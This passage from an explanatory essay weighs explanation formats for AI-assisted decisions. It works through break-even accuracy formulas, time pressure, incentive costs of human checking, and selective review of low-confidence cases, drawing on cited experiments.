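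However, knowledge only helps if it is relevant to the AI's error. Jabbour's participants knew a great deal about respiratory failure, but many did not know that a model could be biased. MIT Solve's experts knew the competition well, but in the earliest version of that paper, written reasons influenced them and the community screeners about equally. The experts may have had little advantage because there is little anyone can check when judging an untested idea.

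Professionals also answer to other people for their decisions, which could make them think more carefully or just avoid risk. Okoone's summary of the MIT Solve research suggests that rejection feels easier to justify because it keeps things as they are and commits no money. The AI's written reasons then provide the justification. For example, a loan officer who follows the AI's advice to refuse an applicant can copy its explanation into her file. If he approves her against that advice, he has to write his own justification and take the blame if she defaults.

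Doctors in the clinical experiments had little accountability, because they judged invented or past patients and nobody's treatment depended on their answers. The AI was also wrong as often as in many laboratory experiments. A quarter of the advice on chest X-rays was wrong, and half of the predictions in the respiratory study came from a biased model.

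## Weighing added effort against errors caught

A hospital or bank choosing an explanation format for daily use has to decide whether the errors the format prevents are worth the extra work. The answer depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong, and a short formula can account for this.

### The net gain of a format

*net gain per decision = (AI's error rate × fall in overreliance × cost of accepting a wrong recommendation) − (AI's accuracy × rise in underreliance × cost of rejecting a right one) − cost of the added time*

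In Lee and Chew's experiment, 17 people assessed stroke patients' movements with an AI that was right in 37.5% of cases. Counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 46 percentage points (39 of 85) and raised underreliance by 20 (10 of 51). The experiment doesn't establish how to weigh these mistakes or the time spent, but if both mistakes are equally harmful, the gain before counting time is 62.5% × 46 − 37.5% × 20, or about 21 more right decisions per 100.

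Participants took 18 seconds longer per decision when shown counterfactual explanations, which works out to about 84 seconds of extra review per additional correct decision. For a reviewer paid £30 an hour, that time costs 70p, a low price for a correct medical assessment. The next table applies the same changes in reliance to more accurate systems.

| AI accuracy | Extra wrong outputs rejected per 100 decisions | Extra right outputs rejected per 100 decisions | Change in right decisions | Extra review per right decision gained |
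|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 28.7 | 7.4 | +21.3 | 84 seconds |
| 50% | 22.9 | 9.8 | +13.1 | 137 seconds |
| 60% | 18.4 | 11.8 | +6.6 | 273 seconds |
| 70% | 13.8 | 13.7 | 0 | |
| 79% | 9.6 | 15.5 | −5.9 | |
| 93% | 3.2 | 18.2 | −15.0 | |

With equal costs, and ignoring time, the gain disappears at this accuracy:

*break-even accuracy = fall in overreliance ÷ (fall in overreliance + rise in underreliance)*

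The break-even accuracy here is about 70%, below the models' F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.93 in ordinary testing. F1 is not the same as accuracy, but counterfactual explanations would probably do more harm than good at that level of performance.

The calculation assumes that people's acceptance rates would stay the same with a better AI. They probably wouldn't, since people who see fewer errors have less reason to reject anything. The calculation also counts every rejection of a wrong output as a correct decision. The AI's scores ran from 0 to 2, so someone who rejected a wrong score may have chosen another wrong one.

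The sample is also so small that break-even accuracy would be 61% if participants had rejected five more correct outputs, and 82% if they had rejected five fewer. Break-even accuracy also differs between the two groups, at 52% for the therapists and 81% for the students. The therapists needed about four minutes of extra review for each additional correct decision, and the students needed about one minute.

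### When one mistake costs more than the other

A missed error often does more harm than a false rejection. If it does ten times as much harm, the fall in overreliance counts ten times as much in the break-even formula, and the accuracy threshold for Lee and Chew's counterfactuals rises from 70% to 96%. The format would then be worth using with both of their models, if an F1 score is a fair guide to accuracy. Results from other experiments change similarly.

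| Comparison | Break-even accuracy, equal costs | Break-even accuracy, missed error costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals added to feature explanations (Lee and Chew) | 70% | 96% |
| Cognitive forcing instead of ordinary explanations (Buçinca and colleagues) | About 80% | 97% |
| Sources instead of explanations (Kim and colleagues) | 75% | 97% |
| Reasons for both verdicts instead of one (Si and colleagues) | 60% | 94% |

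The right ratio can depend on what the AI recommends. Suppose lending to someone who defaults costs a bank ten times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. When the AI recommends approval, accepting a wrong recommendation is the more expensive mistake, and the threshold for Lee and Chew's counterfactuals is 96%. When the AI recommends refusal, rejecting a correct recommendation is more expensive, and the threshold falls to 19%. The bank would therefore want the loan officer to check recommended approvals more closely than recommended refusals, though an applicant who needs the loan might want the opposite.

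Workers also spend time on more than reading explanations. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who detects an error has to redo the task, and deeper checks can become increasingly demanding. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of files, and the loan officer catches half of those errors and takes 20 minutes to redo each one. That adds an average of one minute per file, which could easily exceed the time he spends reading explanations.

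A format that saves time can be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent any errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### Decisions under time pressure

People in a hurry may not be able to spend another 18 seconds on a decision. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using logic puzzles in which participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. One medicine was best, another was acceptable and earned half a point, and the rest were wrong. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, the acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%.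 Its explanation named an intermediate symptom that participants could check against the rules.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. People who had worked with timers kept working fast after the timers were removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. A second experiment therefore assigned 316 new people to work either with or without timers for 20 minutes. The timers showed the time left in the session and a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Overreliance here means accepting a recommendation that was wrong or merely acceptable.

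| Design | Accuracy, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Overreliance, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 86 | | 51% | 44 | |
| Recommendation and explanation at once | 77% | 76 | 41% | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 79% | 79 | 36% | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, the two AI designs performed about equally well on every measure. With timers, answering before seeing the AI's advice reduced overreliance by 15 percentage points but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and accuracy did not differ significantly. At these averages, someone with 20 minutes would score about 22 points by seeing the advice at once and 17 by answering first, but seeing it at once would also lose them about eight points to mistakes instead of five. An emergency department with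 a queue might prefer to see the advice at once, while a pharmacist checking doses might prefer to answer first.

Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who overrelied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. An exploratory analysis covered participants who saw a random mix of designs under time pressure. On hard puzzles, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised the accuracy of the more reliant half from 55% to 70%. The less reliant half were about as accurate with either design, and faster when they saw the advice immediately. A system could therefore use someone's early decisions to determine whether to slow them down, but the experiment didn't test such a system. The analysis also included fewer than 50 people, split into two groups.

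### The cost of vigilance

As an AI becomes more accurate, catching each error takes more time. If each decision took 18 extra seconds and overreliance fell as much as it did in Lee and Chew's study, a reviewer would spend about one extra minute per error caught when the AI is right 37.5% of the time, and 33 minutes when it is right 98% of the time.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that this makes human oversight increasingly expensive, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose the loan officer values the effort of checking a file at 50p, and checking catches half of the AI's errors. The bank can't see whether he checks, so it pays a bonus for each correct decision. Checking helps him earn the bonus only when the AI is wrong and he notices.

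*smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile = cost of a check ÷ (AI's error rate × share of errors a check catches)*

| AI's error rate | Smallest bonus per right decision |
|---|---|
| 20% | £5 |
| 5% | £20 |
| 1% | £100 |
| 0.1% | £1,000 |

The officer also earns the bonus on every file the AI gets right. At an error rate of 1%, the bank would pay almost £100 per file for a check that costs him 50p. A better explanation format could halve both the cost of a check and the bonus, but a tenfold fall in the error rate would still multiply the bonus by ten.

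According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, an organisation in this position might rationally delay adopting a better AI, accept occasional failures without human review, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain effort grows at least as fast as 1 ÷ the error rate. More complicated rules based on accuracy may slow the growth, but the payment still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

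Yin and colleagues propose planting errors whose correct answers the employer already knows, and paying a bonus for catching them. If the bank planted errors in 2% of files and paid £50 for each one caught, the officer would earn an average of £1 per file checked if he caught them all, however accurate the AI was. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or he could learn to spot them and ignore everything else. The bank would also have to correct any he missed before they affected an applicant.

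Both arguments are theoretical and leave out some motives. Yin and colleagues assume that payments are never negative, so the bank can't fine the officer for mistakes. A doctor who could lose her licence has a reason to check the AI's advice besides any bonus, and some people check because they care about the result. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds the complication that workers may misjudge how capable the AI is and so put in too much or too little effort.

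### Demanding formats for doubtful cases

The Wharton summary suggests that oversight takes less effort when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. A bank could apply this by showing explanations in a demanding format only when the AI is unsure. Suppose the AI makes ten errors in 100 loan files, and eight of those errors are in the 20 files it marks as doubtful. The table assumes the changes in reliance and time that Lee and Chew observed, with equal costs for both mistakes.

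| Files shown with the demanding format | AI errors among them | Change in right decisions | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 | −13.1 | 30 minutes |
| The 20 doubtful files | 8 | +1.3 | 6 minutes |

Selecting only the doubtful files turns a loss into a small gain because the AI is right in only 60% of them, below the 70% threshold. The result depends on the AI's accuracy within the selected group. This may explain why Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanations for beer reviews did not improve overall accuracy, since the AI was right in 72% of the cases that triggered them.

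*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested a stricter policy, in which people never saw the cases where the AI was confident. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, using web searches if they wished, and earned 35 cents for each right answer. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. Under the selective policies, the AI decided alone when it was more than about two-thirds sure. The second stage, in September 2024, had 2,000 people judge 40 statements each.

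| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| People decide only doubtful cases and see the estimate | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |
| People decide only doubtful cases without the estimate | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |

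Having people review only the cases where the AI was unsure raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and more than halved their work. When the AI was confident, people who reviewed its estimate did worse than if they had followed it, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. They also put less effort into those cases. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure.

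Even the best policy took about 21 minutes of human work for each additional right answer. It raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points over letting the AI decide everything, and required 20 seconds of work per statement. The August 2026 version of the paper estimates what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right 86.4% of the time with web access. The best policy would send people 13.9% of the statements and improve accuracy by only 0.4 points. If people reviewed everything, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, and they haven't been tested with new participants. The experiment also compared ways of sharing a probability, so it doesn't show which explanation format would work best for statements the AI is unsure about.

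### When the system's doubt is wrong

Agarwal and colleagues first calibrated the AI's estimates against known answers, so that about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true really were. Without calibration, a selective policy can miss the cases it is meant to catch, because neural networks are often wrong when they report high confidence, as *AI, Take the Wheel* notes. If only five of the ten errors in the loan example were in the doubtful files, the other five would reach the officer in a format that gave him no reason to look closely. The demanding format would then reduce right decisions by about 0.7 instead of increasing them by 1.3.

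People rarely notice by themselves when an AI's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80% in different groups. Advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the AI was well calibrated, but by only 7.2 points when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident. People adopted 41% of the wrong advice from the overconfident AI and 28% from the calibrated one. Only about a quarter of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem.

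In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on their answers. About three-quarters then recognised the miscalibration. They followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often but rejected its right advice more often, so their overall results did not improve significantly. Correcting the confidence figures before anyone sees them therefore seems better than warning people about them. A bank could do this by fully reviewing a random sample of the files on which the system reported high confidence, then comparing the error rate with the stated confidence.

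Showing advice only some of the time can also change how people treat the advice they see. When Swaroop and colleagues gave immediate advice on only some puzzles, participants without timers overrelied on it more than people who received it on every puzzle. Another option is to select cases by the user's trust instead of the AI's uncertainty, as Srinivasan and Thomason did.

A bank could also reserve demanding formats for its largest loans, whatever the AI's confidence. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) similarly argues that human oversight of AI agents takes too much effort to apply to every small action. The formula supports this, because expensive mistakes raise the break-even accuracy. But high stakes alone may not make people check better. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes deliberated for longer, yet tended to defer more to wrong recommendations. The increase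 in deference was only a trend, but it suggests that high-stakes decisions may need a format that makes errors easier to find, as well as a warning that the decision is important.

### Why preference is a poor guide

Users notice the effort a format requires, but often never learn which errors it would have prevented. Lee and Chew's participants said they would be more willing to use the version without counterfactuals, although they accepted more wrong outputs when using it. One therapist thought that version was "more accurate", but the AI was equally accurate in both.

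A format can make people more confident without making them more accurate. The faster interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* raised participants' confidence but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and explanations had much the same effect on students solving visual puzzles in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Ratings sometimes match performance, but an organisation can't know whether they do without measuring performance too.

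A format that people dislike is also not necessarily effective. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) repeats the common claim that people often find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, but the ratings collected by Buçinca and colleagues only partly support that claim.

Users' preferences are still useful for estimating how burdensome the effort feels, which time spent doesn't fully capture. They may also help predict whether a benefit will last. A loan officer who hates a format may learn to click through it, in which case the fall in overreliance measured in his first week would overstate the gain for the rest of the year.
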